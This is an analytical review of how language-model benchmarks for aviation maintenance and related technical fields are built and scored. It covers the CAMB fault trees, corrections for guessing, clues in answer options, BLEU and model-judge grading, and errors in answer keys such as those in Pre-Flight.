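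Accuracy alone does not show whether a model scored below 75% because it cannot tell the entries apart or because it answers "match" too readily. The lowest-scoring model must have accepted at least 44% of the false pairs, since there are too few true pairs to account for its errors. The builder could instead publish the share of true pairs accepted and the share of false pairs rejected. A model that always gave the same answer would average 50% across the two. Alternatively, the benchmark could show each fault with all four entries and ask for the best one, which is closer to how a technician uses a manual.

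Models also find matches too readily in other maintenance tests. For *DiagFlowBench*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) turned 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer into 1,676 conversations. In half of them, the operator reports something the flowchart does not cover, and the model should then decline to name a next step. The ten models tested invented a step in 2.2% to 8.6% of these cases and chose a real step that did not apply in 15.7% to 67.4%. A program that checks only whether a recommended task exists in the manual would miss the second kind of error.

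### The weather-radar case

Matching covers the work only until the technician finds the entry. To test the steps after that, Zhang and colleagues turned past repairs of Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s into fault trees. A language model drafted each tree from the written case, and people corrected it. Each tree starts from the observed fault and branches into possible causes and checks, and the root cause should be at the end of a branch.

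The only case printed in full concerns a weather radar that malfunctioned three times in nine days. The system consists of a control panel, a transceiver, an antenna and a drive unit that moves it.

On 5 April, the crew saw storm clouds on the display in clear weather, even with the radar's sensitivity at its lowest setting. Technicians replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the next crew saw the same false weather. At the following stop, technicians found burn marks where the antenna meets its drive unit and replaced both.

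On 9 April, a crew reported that the radar was working poorly. Technicians refitted the transceiver and cleaned its connectors. An observer on a later flight thought the radar was scanning 3 degrees too low, but an inspection after landing found the antenna angle normal.

On 14 April, the radar failed with the code WXR FAIL. Technicians measured the wiring and then moved the transceiver to another aircraft. The fault moved with it, which suggested that the transceiver was faulty. The first aircraft had no further radar faults.

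The finished tree has four levels:

- **Root:** the events of 5 April, including all the replacements, and the complaint of 9 April.
  - **Second level:** technicians refit the transceiver and clean the connectors, the scan appears 3 degrees low, and WXR FAIL appears on 14 April.
    - **First branch:** technicians move the transceiver to another aircraft, and the fault follows it.
      - They replace the transceiver, and the fault does not return. The tree marks this as a cause.
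    - **Second branch:** the low scan points to a defective drive unit or a mistake by the crew. The tree marks this as a cause too.
      - The drive unit is new, so the staff keep watching it. No further reports follow.
      - If the problem persists, they should test the antenna angle and consider a replacement. The recorded result is that the fault did not recur after replacement.

This tree has several defects even after human correction. The burn marks explained the first fault, but the root already includes both them and their repair, so the model never has to find them. In the original analysis, the failure of 14 April is a separate fault, but the tree places it below the earlier complaints as if they shared a cause.

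The last entry is wrong. In the written case, testing and replacement were planned only if the low scan came back. The claim that the fault did not recur after replacement probably comes from the account of 5 April, when technicians replaced the antenna and drive unit. The second branch also presents a cause as established when the analysis left it open. One tree cannot show how common such errors are, but Zhang and colleagues chose to print this one as their example.

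### Cutting a tree into prediction steps

Zhang and colleagues cut each tree into steps, one for each level, and ask the model to solve one step at a time rather than the whole case at once. At every step, they give it the correct history up to that point. In a shorter example from the version for embedding models, the first query contains only an abnormal exhaust gas temperature reading, and the expected answer is to measure the resistance of the temperature probes. The second query adds that measurement, and the expected answer is to measure the probe groups section by section to isolate the fault.

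In the radar case, the first prompt gives the history up to the complaint of 9 April. It adds a note on the radar's components and the effect of burn marks, with references to the relevant parts of the AMM and FIM. The model must then list up to five "next most probable causes". By the rule that Zhang and colleagues describe, the remaining steps would run as follows:

1. From the root, the model should predict the contents of the second level.
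2. With the second level added to the history, it should predict the two branches.
3. With one branch added, it should predict what lies at the end of that branch.

The first step is almost impossible to answer exactly. The prompt asks for causes, but the second level contains a repair and two later events, and nobody on 9 April could have predicted a failure code five days later. A model that suggested a poor connection would presumably earn credit because the technicians cleaned the connectors. The history nearly gives away the answer to the last step on the first branch, because it already records that the fault followed the transceiver to another aircraft.

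Supplying the correct history at each step makes scores comparable because every model starts from the same position. But it also hides how a model would recover from its own mistakes, which matters because a technician who has spent an hour on the wrong component has to continue from there.

Scores on the fault trees range from 26% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 58% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. Kimi-K2, the best model at naming the faulty system, scored only 28%, which supports treating diagnosis as a separate ability. With only 50 samples, small differences between models mean little.

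It is also unclear whether the 50 samples are whole trees or single steps. Zhang and colleagues say that the answer to one sample may appear in the query of another, which suggests that they are counting steps. The radar tree yields four steps, so if it is typical, the dataset may cover only about a dozen repairs. The published scores are all even numbers, as they would be if each of the 50 samples were marked right or wrong, but the grading scheme the paper describes also allows half marks.

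### A recorded repair as the correct answer

A corrected and carefully divided tree would still depend on what the technicians happened to do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real case often allows several valid sequences of deductions. In the radar case, the first technicians replaced a control panel and a transceiver that were working, according to the later analysis. A model that advised inspecting the antenna first would have done better than the technicians, but a grader who compared its answer with the record might mark it wrong. A panel of engineers could reduce this problem by listing every reasonable next check, ideally before they learn how the case ended.

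A replaced part is also not necessarily faulty. Technicians under time pressure may replace the component most likely to be at fault so that the aircraft can leave, and the log then records a replacement whether or not the part had failed. Ihshaish and colleagues used the assembly that the workshop replaced as the correct label, but concede that such labels contain errors.

Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, found that repair notes identify the system more reliably than the failure. They used a language model to label 16,316 wind-farm maintenance records, then checked a sample of 800 against the original text. The text supported 94.8% of the system codes but only 77.5% of the entries about what had failed. They add that work orders record what people did, and that establishing a physical cause requires other evidence, such as sensor data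 and alarm logs. By the same reasoning, CAMB's labels for aircraft systems are probably more reliable than its root causes.

Staff often infer a cause from the fact that the fault did not return. This is weak evidence when the fault is intermittent, because it may disappear for weeks without any repair. After the radar complaint of 9 April, the lack of further reports could be explained by a mistaken observer, a dirty connector or a drive unit that worked normally for a few days. Moving the transceiver to another aircraft was a much better test because the fault moved too. A benchmark builder could label each root cause with the evidence for it, such as a workshop inspection, a swap or the fault not returning, and score only the well-supported causes.

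The builder can also invent the faults, so that their causes are known from the start. For *JFTA-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models draft most of a set of 126 fault trees for complex systems, including aerospace ones, and experts reviewed them. These are fault trees in the usual engineering sense, which set out all the ways component failures can combine to produce a system failure, whereas a CAMB tree follows one historical case.

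The program picks one or more faults from a tree and simulates a user who describes the symptoms vaguely and sometimes corrects an earlier statement. The model can ask questions in any order and succeeds only if it finds every fault within a limited number of turns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 53.76% of 3,130 cases. This design avoids uncertain causes and does not penalise an unusual order of checks. However, the trees contain only the failures that someone thought to include, so they cannot show whether a model would handle the odd coincidences of a real repair. A maintenance benchmark could use invented faults to test how models search and a smaller set of well-proven repairs to test whether that skill carries over.

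### Questions about many records at once

Fault trees concern one aircraft at a time, but maintenance managers also need to spot patterns, such as a component that fails mostly in winter. *KEO* (Ai, Karr and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 133 questions that covers both needs. The benchmark draws on the OMIn collection, which Mealey, Karr and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence*.

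OMIn contains 2,748 reports from the FAA's public database of accidents and incidents. Mealey and colleagues kept reports from eight incident types related to maintenance. The reports average 17 words and describe what pilots and ground crew noticed, not what technicians did. One reads in part "After takeoff, engine quit" and gives the cause as frozen fuel drains that nobody had emptied before the flight.

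KEO's 83 "global sensemaking" questions are about patterns across the collection, such as how hydraulic leaks in landing gear vary between classes of aircraft. The other 50 questions cover what action someone could take for a given problem. Their answers come from MaintNet, a separate public set of aviation maintenance logs that pairs each problem with the recorded action, so they have the same weakness as CAMB's recorded repairs. In one example, the problem is a vibrating fuel pump and the correct answer is to replace the pump and run a vibration diagnostic.

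Ai and colleagues took several precautions to keep the answers out of the material the models could search. They set aside 500 OMIn reports for retrieval and used the other 2,248 only to compute statistics on failures, seasons and aircraft types. GPT-4o wrote the pattern questions from a summary of those statistics, and Ai and colleagues say it was not given the raw reports. However, one of the three question-writing prompts they print has a slot for sample maintenance records, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. They also kept MaintNet out of the searchable collection so that a model could not look up the recorded action. These precautions do not prevent contamination, because the FAA reports and MaintNet are public and may have been in the models' training data.

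The experiment compared answers given from memory, with retrieved passages of text, and with a knowledge graph, a network that links items such as "fuel tank sumps frozen" and "engine quit" and records how often each link occurs. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. On the pattern questions, Gemma 3 scored 3.65 from memory, 4.11 with text passages and 4.37 with a graph built from the 500 reports. The order of the three methods was the same for the two smaller models.

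Retrieval made little difference on the action questions. Text passages raised scores by at most 0.12 points over memory alone, and the graph lowered the score of one model, Phi-4. Incident reports contain few repair instructions, so there was little useful material to retrieve.

The gain on pattern questions is harder to interpret because those questions have no reference answers. The grader judged qualities such as synthesis and strategic value without checking the claimed patterns against the statistics, so an answer could report a seasonal trend that does not exist and still score well. The statistics from the 2,248 reports could provide an answer key if the questions asked for something checkable, such as which component failed most often in winter.

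### Confidential manuals and records

OMIn exists partly because better data are hard to obtain. Mealey and colleagues write that proprietary datasets hold back public research on maintenance text. Even researchers with access to such data may be unable to share much of it. Ihshaish and colleagues could not publish the typical length of GE's repair texts in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and they used an invented record to show what the texts look like.

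Confidentiality also limits which models an organisation can test. Mealey and colleagues considered only tools that run without sending data to a third party. Ai and colleagues used small, locally run models to answer the questions, although they used GPT-4o to write and grade them. An airline that follows the same rule will need scores for models it can run itself, and those models may be much weaker than the best available.

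To publish company procedures, Gil de Avalle and colleagues removed the manufacturer's identifying details and moved each flowchart into a neutral industrial setting while preserving its logic. Company experts checked the result before the company approved its release. This method suits tests of whether models follow a given procedure. It would suit CAMB's matching task less well, because replacing aircraft terms with neutral ones would remove the trade knowledge the task is meant to measure.

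Zhang and colleagues released CAMB openly, including tasks made from FIM and TSM text, but do not discuss copyright or permission from the manufacturers and airlines. They also masked the repair records inconsistently, hiding part of each aircraft's registration in the radar tree but printing both registrations in full in the written case a page earlier. A builder using airline records should agree on the terms of release before collecting them and check every version of a case for identifying details, including the drafts and examples that go into the article.

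## Multiple-choice questions and written answers

A model can answer a benchmark question by picking from a list of options or by writing its own answer. To pick, it only has to recognise that one option fits better than the others. Writing is closer to real use, since a technician who asks about an inoperative pitot heater does not supply four possible causes. Builders still favour multiple choice because a program can mark it instantly. A written answer can be correct in many wordings, so a person or a program has to judge each one.

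### Correcting for guessing

A model that picks from a list gets some answers right by luck. Suppose it knows the answers to a share *c* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy *p* is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*. Solving for *c* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*c* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

The best multiple-choice score on CAMB was 68.87%. If every question has four options, like the sample question in Zhang and colleagues' paper, the score corrected for guessing is (0.6887 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 58.5%. A score of 80% on true-or-false questions would be corrected to (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 60%. The raw scores differ by about 11 points, but the corrected scores are almost the same.

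The correction does not change how models rank on a single test if every question has the same number of options. It matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options. For example, European licence papers offer three options per question, and a model with a corrected score of 58.5% would be expected to get about 72% on one, which is closer to the 75% pass mark than its uncorrected score of 68.87%.

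The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is rarely true. A model that could always rule out two of four options and then guessed between the rest would score 50%. Its corrected score would be 33%, although it knew none of the answers. A model that often picks a plausible wrong option can score below chance, which makes its corrected score negative. The correction is therefore a rough adjustment for the format and does not measure knowledge.

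### Clues in the options

How easily a model can rule out options depends on the wrong ones, which test writers call distractors. The options in the earlier question about a heater that draws no current were an open circuit in the heating element, a short circuit in the element, and a blocked pressure tube. Two of these concern the element, so a candidate who knew nothing about circuits might discard the blocked tube and have an even chance of guessing correctly.

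A better distractor would be a break in the wiring between the circuit breaker and the connector. It would attract someone who had overlooked the voltage at the connector, so choosing it would reveal a specific mistake. A faulty current sensor would also be plausible, but it could be a correct answer if the report of zero current came from that sensor.

Researchers look for such clues by hiding the question and showing a model only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone and tested it on questions outside its training set. It scored 39% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional subjects, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so blind guessing would score 10%. After correction for guessing, these scores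 are 19% and 34%. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra distractors, which seem to have made the right answer easier to spot. Qwen3-4B scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

These results show that the clues exist, but not that models rely on them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on the MMLU-Pro options, but stronger models do well without it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

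They then studied 180 samples of reasoning that three of the models wrote on ARC. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly. A high score from the options alone is therefore a reason to inspect the questions, but it does not prove that they are bad.

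One of their examples was easy to fix. The question asked which item could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

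Making a test harder can introduce other faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions. It found that the machine-written distractors in MMLU-Pro lowered scores, but some were implausible and others were correct answers. Across the benchmarks, models tended to score lower on items with several writing errors, and removing those items changed model rankings more than chance would explain. The audit used a language model that agreed with human annotators on about 81% of the writing-error labels, so its counts for any one benchmark are estimates.

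Zhang and colleagues do not report an options-only test for CAMB. Anyone could run one on the released questions, and a score near 25%, the chance level, would suggest that the options don't give away the answers. Questions like their sample may be hard to answer from the options alone because all four options are places on the aircraft.

### The same questions with and without options

DGEval, the dangerous-goods benchmark, comes close to a direct comparison of the two formats because it repeats 360 of its 520 multiple-choice questions without options. Thomas and colleagues tested 35 model configurations (13 models, some at several thinking settings), and the mean score was 65.7% with options and 59.1% without. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost far more than the average of 6.6 points.

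The table shows six configurations. The corrected column is calculated from the published scores, assuming every item has four options and one right answer, which is true of more than 90% of them.

| Model and thinking setting | Multiple choice (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Written answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 95.8 | 94.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 90.7 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
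| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 72.1 | 62.8 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 (31B), off | 66.2 | 54.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B), off | 60.2 | 46.9 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), off | 36.3 | 15.1 | 39.2 |
| *Mean of all 35* | 65.7 | 54.3 | 59.1 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that open-weight models can identify correct answers but struggle to produce them unaided. Guessing could explain much of why Gemma 4 (31B) lost more points than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the answer options were removed. A weaker model has more questions to guess at, so it loses more without the options. Gemma's score fell by 22.1 points and Gemini's by 9.8, but measured from scores corrected for guessing, the falls are 10.8 and 8.4.

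The corrected mean is lower than the mean for written answers, which would be odd if both formats measured the same knowledge on the same scale. Even without correction, 11 of the 35 configurations did better on the written questions. One possible reason is that the model grading the written answers could award half marks, while the multiple-choice section gave partial credit only on the few questions with several right answers.

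The questions also differed, because Thomas and colleagues dropped 160 items from the written section that made no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of these". If those items were unusually hard, removing them would have raised the written scores. The team could settle this by reporting multiple-choice scores for only the 360 shared questions.

Chandak and colleagues compared the two formats on the same questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only the questions that two people judged specific enough to have a single answer without the options. Scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their answers, and some models changed places in the ranking. But the same filter, applied to GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, removed more than half the questions and raised the share on science and technical subjects. A builder who converts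 a maintenance question bank this way should therefore check that the remaining questions still match the test blueprint.

Some questions need rewriting rather than removal. CAMB's sample question asks where a DC power control component is installed. Without the options, a model might reply "in an electronics bay", which is true but does not distinguish the left bay from the aft one. The options showed how much detail the examiner wanted, so a written version would need to ask which bay.

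### NuclearQAv2

A benchmark for nuclear engineering uses three formats and draws conclusions from the differences between them. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, built it at Los Alamos National Laboratory from a single university textbook, John Lamarsh's *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*. The benchmark contains 1,239 questions:

- The 750 boolean questions require a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer. One asks whether alpha and beta decay both produce continuous energy spectra (they do not). Experts wrote some of these questions, and the language model Llama 3 70B generated the rest from the text.
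- The 206 numeric questions come from the textbook's exercises. One asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kg.
- The 283 verbal questions require a few words. One asks for the name of nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons, which is "isotopes". Llama 3 70B generated these too.

The team instructed Llama to avoid questions that were trivial, ambiguous or dependent on seeing the passage. People then screened the results. The benchmark leaves out the textbook's images.

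A numeric answer counts as correct if it is within 15% of the reference, so anything from 170 to 230 kg would pass in the uranium example. This tolerance is reasonable there because the answer depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves behind, which the question does not state. It would be a poor rule for maintenance values because the manual gives its own limits, which are usually narrower.

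The team ran nine models three times each. The table gives their mean scores, with the boolean scores also corrected for guessing.

| Model | Boolean (%) | Boolean, corrected (%) | Numeric (%) | Verbal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 59.8 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 59.2 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2 | 58.5 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
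| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Nova Pro | 57.0 | 14.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | −23.4 | 3.1 | 51.6 |

Six of the nine models that Yuchi and colleagues tested scored highest on verbal questions. Only gpt-oss-120B and the two Llama models scored highest on boolean ones, and after correction for guessing, the boolean score is the lowest of the three for every model. These results do not support the paper's claim that most models do best on boolean questions because of "the relative ease of factual recognition".

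The scores on the three sets do not show that facts are the hardest part of nuclear engineering, because the sets contain different questions and their formats do not separate abilities as neatly as the team suggests. The team uses the verbal questions to test conceptual understanding, but naming isotopes depends on recall as much as judging a statement about decay does. A builder would have to test facts and concepts in the same format to learn whether facts are easier.

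The correction also fails for Mistral 7B, which did much worse than a coin toss. The instructions required models to put the answer in a box written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the weaker models may have lost marks for not doing so.

The numeric scores also depend on the protocol. The instructions asked for a number without any reasoning, which makes calculations with several steps harder for a model. The published settings also cut off the model's answer at the first full stop, so a correct answer of 0.72 would become 0 and be marked wrong, while 6.5 would become 6 and still pass under the 15% rule. If the team used these settings, some of the apparent weakness in calculation comes from the marking.

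The overall score has the same problems. It weights each category by its number of questions, so the boolean items, where guessing helps most, make up about 60% of it.

### Scoring written answers by shared words

The easiest way to mark a longer written answer is to count the words it shares with the reference. BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation, calculates the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference. Scores range from 0 (no match) to 1 (an exact match).

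Suppose the reference answer to a question about the failed probe is "Install the new probe with a new gasket and tighten the four screws to 25 pound-inches before the leak check." (The torque is invented.) The table shows how two answers score against it, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

| Answer | Single words shared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Install the new probe with a new gasket and tighten the four screws to **250** pound-inches before the leak check. | 19 of 20 | 0.86 |
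| Fit the replacement probe using a fresh gasket, torque all four screws to 25 pound-inches, then test it for leaks. | 9 of 20 | 0.21 |

The answer with the higher score tells the technician to apply ten times the correct torque, which could strip the threads or break the screws. For that answer, the shares for runs of one to four words are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17. Only the runs that contain the wrong number fail to match. The other answer is correct but loses most of its marks for saying "fit" instead of "install" and "fresh" instead of "new".

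CAMB uses BLEU for its translation task, in which language models translate English aviation text into Chinese. Zhang and colleagues count a translation as correct if its BLEU score is above 0.05, and the models scored between 65.6% and 71.1% by this rule. The threshold is very low for a long passage, so a translation could omit the word "not" from a warning and still pass easily.

The rule can also reject correct translations of short terms. Half the entries in the dataset have a length of 3 or less, probably counted in words or characters. The sample term, "keel beam", is usually three characters in Chinese, so it contains no run of four characters. Some versions of BLEU would therefore score even a perfect translation 0, while others adjust for short texts. Zhang and colleagues do not say which version they used. Exact matching against a list of accepted translations would suit single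 terms better.

Overlap scores are even more misleading when the task is to recommend a repair. In *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs* (Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society conference, 2025), Kumar, Farahat and Gupta asked models to predict the corrective action for a problem in an aircraft log. They used MaintNet, the public collection that also supplied KEO's action questions. They kept the 2,859 problems with exactly one recorded action and excluded 736 with 2 to 19 actions each, so the test leaves out the problems that most clearly have several reasonable answers.

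Kumar and colleagues compared seven models, then fine-tuned three of the smaller ones by training them further on part of the log. Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score of Gemma-3-4B by as much as 89%, but only from 0.041 to 0.078. GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune, scored 0.051, or about 0.06 with five examples in the prompt. They conclude that the fine-tuned Gemma surpassed GPT-4o on several measures.

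Gemma's gain from fine-tuning may reflect the log's writing style more than better choices of repair. In one of their examples, the rocker arm and push rod on the exhaust side of cylinder 1 were worn, and the log recorded that a mechanic had removed and replaced both. GPT-4o recommended replacing the exhaust rocker arm and push rod on cylinder 1, and it scored 0.09. The fine-tuned Gemma recommended the same repair without giving the cylinder number or the side, but it scored 0.54. It had copied the log's "&", whereas GPT-4o wrote "and". The two models' overall scores also come from different sets of problems, because the fine-tuned model had to be tested on entries it had not trained on.

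Kumar and colleagues also used measures based on embeddings, which compare meaning rather than exact words. These are fairer to paraphrases, but their scores can be hard to interpret. For example, all seven models scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on one of them, BERTScore, before fine-tuning. Changing a digit in an otherwise identical sentence may also barely affect the score. None of the measures in the study directly tests whether the proposed action would fix the aircraft.

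### Language models as judges

Many benchmark builders now use another language model, known as a model judge, to mark answers. A judge can recognise that "fit" and "install" mean the same thing in this context, and it can detect a wrong number if instructed to look for one. It works best when it is given the correct answer.

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the reference answer helps a model mark answers, using mathematics problems that a program can mark reliably. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A far smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 with the reference answer. Multiple-choice marking of the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems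 they could not solve without seeing the options.

On science and general-knowledge questions, judges with a reference answer also agreed with human graders much better than judges without one. When the strongest judges had no reference answer, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. These findings apply to questions with a single correct answer, so they are more relevant to questions about a torque value than to questions about which troubleshooting step to take next. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

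CAMB includes a reference answer for each of its 202 written questions. GPT-4o gives a model's answer 2 points if it essentially covers the core content of the reference, 1 if it contains part of it and 0 if it contains none. The published scores, from 39.4% to 61.9%, match the points earned divided by the 404 available. The top score corresponds to 250 points, which a model could earn with anywhere from 48 to 125 2-point answers. Publishing the number of 2s, 1s and 0s would remove this ambiguity.

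The rubric also measures only what an answer covers, not whether it contains anything false. An answer that included the whole reference and then added a dangerous instruction could still earn 2 points. The answer with the torque of 250 would probably earn 1, the same as an answer that left out the torque, even though a technician given no torque might look it up in the manual.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades for the fault trees, but not for the written questions. They used answers from the models with the lowest and highest fault-tree scores, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. They present the results as charts and do not discuss how often the graders agreed. GPT-4o also had different instructions for grading the written questions, so the comparison gives little evidence that those grades are reliable.

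The GPT-4o prompt for the fault trees specifies a grade of 1 or 0, whereas human graders could also award half marks. The published fault-tree scores may come from GPT-4o's grades rather than the human ones, which may explain why they are all even numbers.

DGEval reports a more detailed check of its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the check did not cover the grades of correct, partial or incorrect that determine the benchmark scores. For the check, the judge instead rated 90 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy, clarity and completeness. Two dangerous-goods experts then reviewed 100 of the resulting 450 ratings. One broadly agreed with 74% of them and the other with 71%.

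Thomas and colleagues regard this as support for the judge's reliability. However, an expert could accept a rating for clarity while knowing that the answer was wrong, and only about a fifth of the reviewed ratings would have concerned factual accuracy. The experts also saw the judge's rating before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. All 90 answers came from Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, so the check does not cover the open-weight models whose scores fell most. The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could favour models from its own family, but they did not test for this.

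The evidence for NuclearQAv2's judge is weaker. Yuchi and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human ones, and they list this as future work. In their published code, the judge is GPT-J-6B, a small, old model not trained to grade answers. Its verdicts determine the verbal scores, which are the highest for six of the nine models.

A maintenance benchmark could divide the marking between a program and a model judge. For each question, the builder would list the details that an answer must get right, such as the torque and its unit, and the program would check those details in the answer against the limits in the manual. The judge would assess the rest. Two licensed engineers would then grade a sample of answers on the same scale as the judge, without seeing its marks. The builder could also take correct answers, change one value in each, and count how many the judge still accepts.

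## Answer keys, human comparison scores and sampling error

A careful judge still gives the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. All the models share one answer key, so its errors can make every score too low while the table still looks orderly. This matters most when builders compare models with people, as Brooker and Hughes do with Pre-Flight, their benchmark on airport and flight operations. The best model they tested scored 82.7%, compared with about 95% for aviation professionals, and they conclude that a substantial gap remains. That conclusion depends on whether the key is right, where the professionals' score came from, and how much either figure could vary by chance.

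### Pre-Flight and its answer key

Pre-Flight has 300 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each. People who had worked in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying wrote and reviewed the questions. They cover airport procedures such as fuelling and towing, US training material for aviation jobs, the standards of the UN's aviation agency ICAO, general aviation trivia and some longer reasoning problems. The categories range from 4 to 152 questions.

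Anyone can check some of the answers. One sample question from Brooker and Hughes gives the departure and arrival times at four aircraft stands and asks for the best order to clear them of snow, at 20 minutes each. Working through the timetable confirms that the keyed order, C, A, B, D, is the only option that clears every stand before its next arrival. To check a question about a regulation, someone has to find the rule and compare it with the key.

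Brooker and Hughes looked for errors among the questions that models missed most often. All 31 models in this analysis missed the same nine questions, eight on US regulations and one on ground operations. The answer key was wrong for two of the nine. One concerned the definition of "operational control", and the other asked who must brief the captain on weather and problems with facilities (the aircraft dispatcher). With the key corrected, every model but one answered them correctly.

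Some of the other seven may also have wrong keys, including one on the difference between a clearway and a stopway, two kinds of area beyond the end of a runway. Four more US questions refer to figures in an FAA booklet that are missing from the prompt, and nearly every model missed those too. If the best model missed all 11 of these questions, removing them would raise its score from 82.7% to 85.8%. The problems found so far would then explain about 3 points of the 12-point gap between the model and the professionals.

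Brooker and Hughes deliberately kept the four questions with missing figures, because a model might infer what the figure shows. But an expert without the booklet would probably get them wrong too, so they are of little use for measuring the gap between models and people. Almost all of the 31 models got these questions wrong, although blind guessing among four or five options would give six to eight models the right answer to each. Either the models favoured wrong options for some shared reason, or the answer key is wrong.

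### When models agree against the key

If 31 models each had an independent 30% chance of missing a question, the chance of all of them missing it would be less than one in a thousand trillion. So when all 31 miss a question, their errors must have a common cause. The answer key may be wrong, or the models may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

The ninth question, on safety cones, is probably a shared mistake. The source manual requires a cone under the tail when an aircraft arrives and leaves the other cones to the airline or to recommendations from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice. The key is right according to that manual, but the question is fair only if it specifies which manual applies.

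Maintenance benchmarks need questions like this one, because technicians have to follow the manual even where it differs from habit. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of error when models opened a Cessna's cabin vents too early after an electrical fire. A builder who deleted every question on which the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key would lose the evidence of this weakness.

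The pattern of disagreement gives some guidance on where to look. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) suggests that leading models will often disagree with a wrong key, and will disagree among themselves when a question is badly written. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add that the strongest models' answers are the most informative. They fitted a curve to each question, giving the probability *P* that a model of ability *θ* matches the key:

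*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor *c* allows for guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key. Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each question twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. If the curve with *d* set to 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong.

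In a test with 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 questions that the method ranked as most suspicious had wrong labels. Counting disagreements among the ten strongest models did almost as well, at 91.5%, while counting them among all the models reached 73.5%. A builder who can run only a few models should therefore use the strongest ones. However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. The test shows that the method finds errors that strong models recognise, but not how often those models are wrong on the same question.

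Faulty answer keys and graders can make a model look less accurate than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review apparent model errors on six benchmarks. On the three that drew on public exercises and similar problems, the physicists attributed only four of 152 apparent errors to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or grading programs that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no marks for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had it in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

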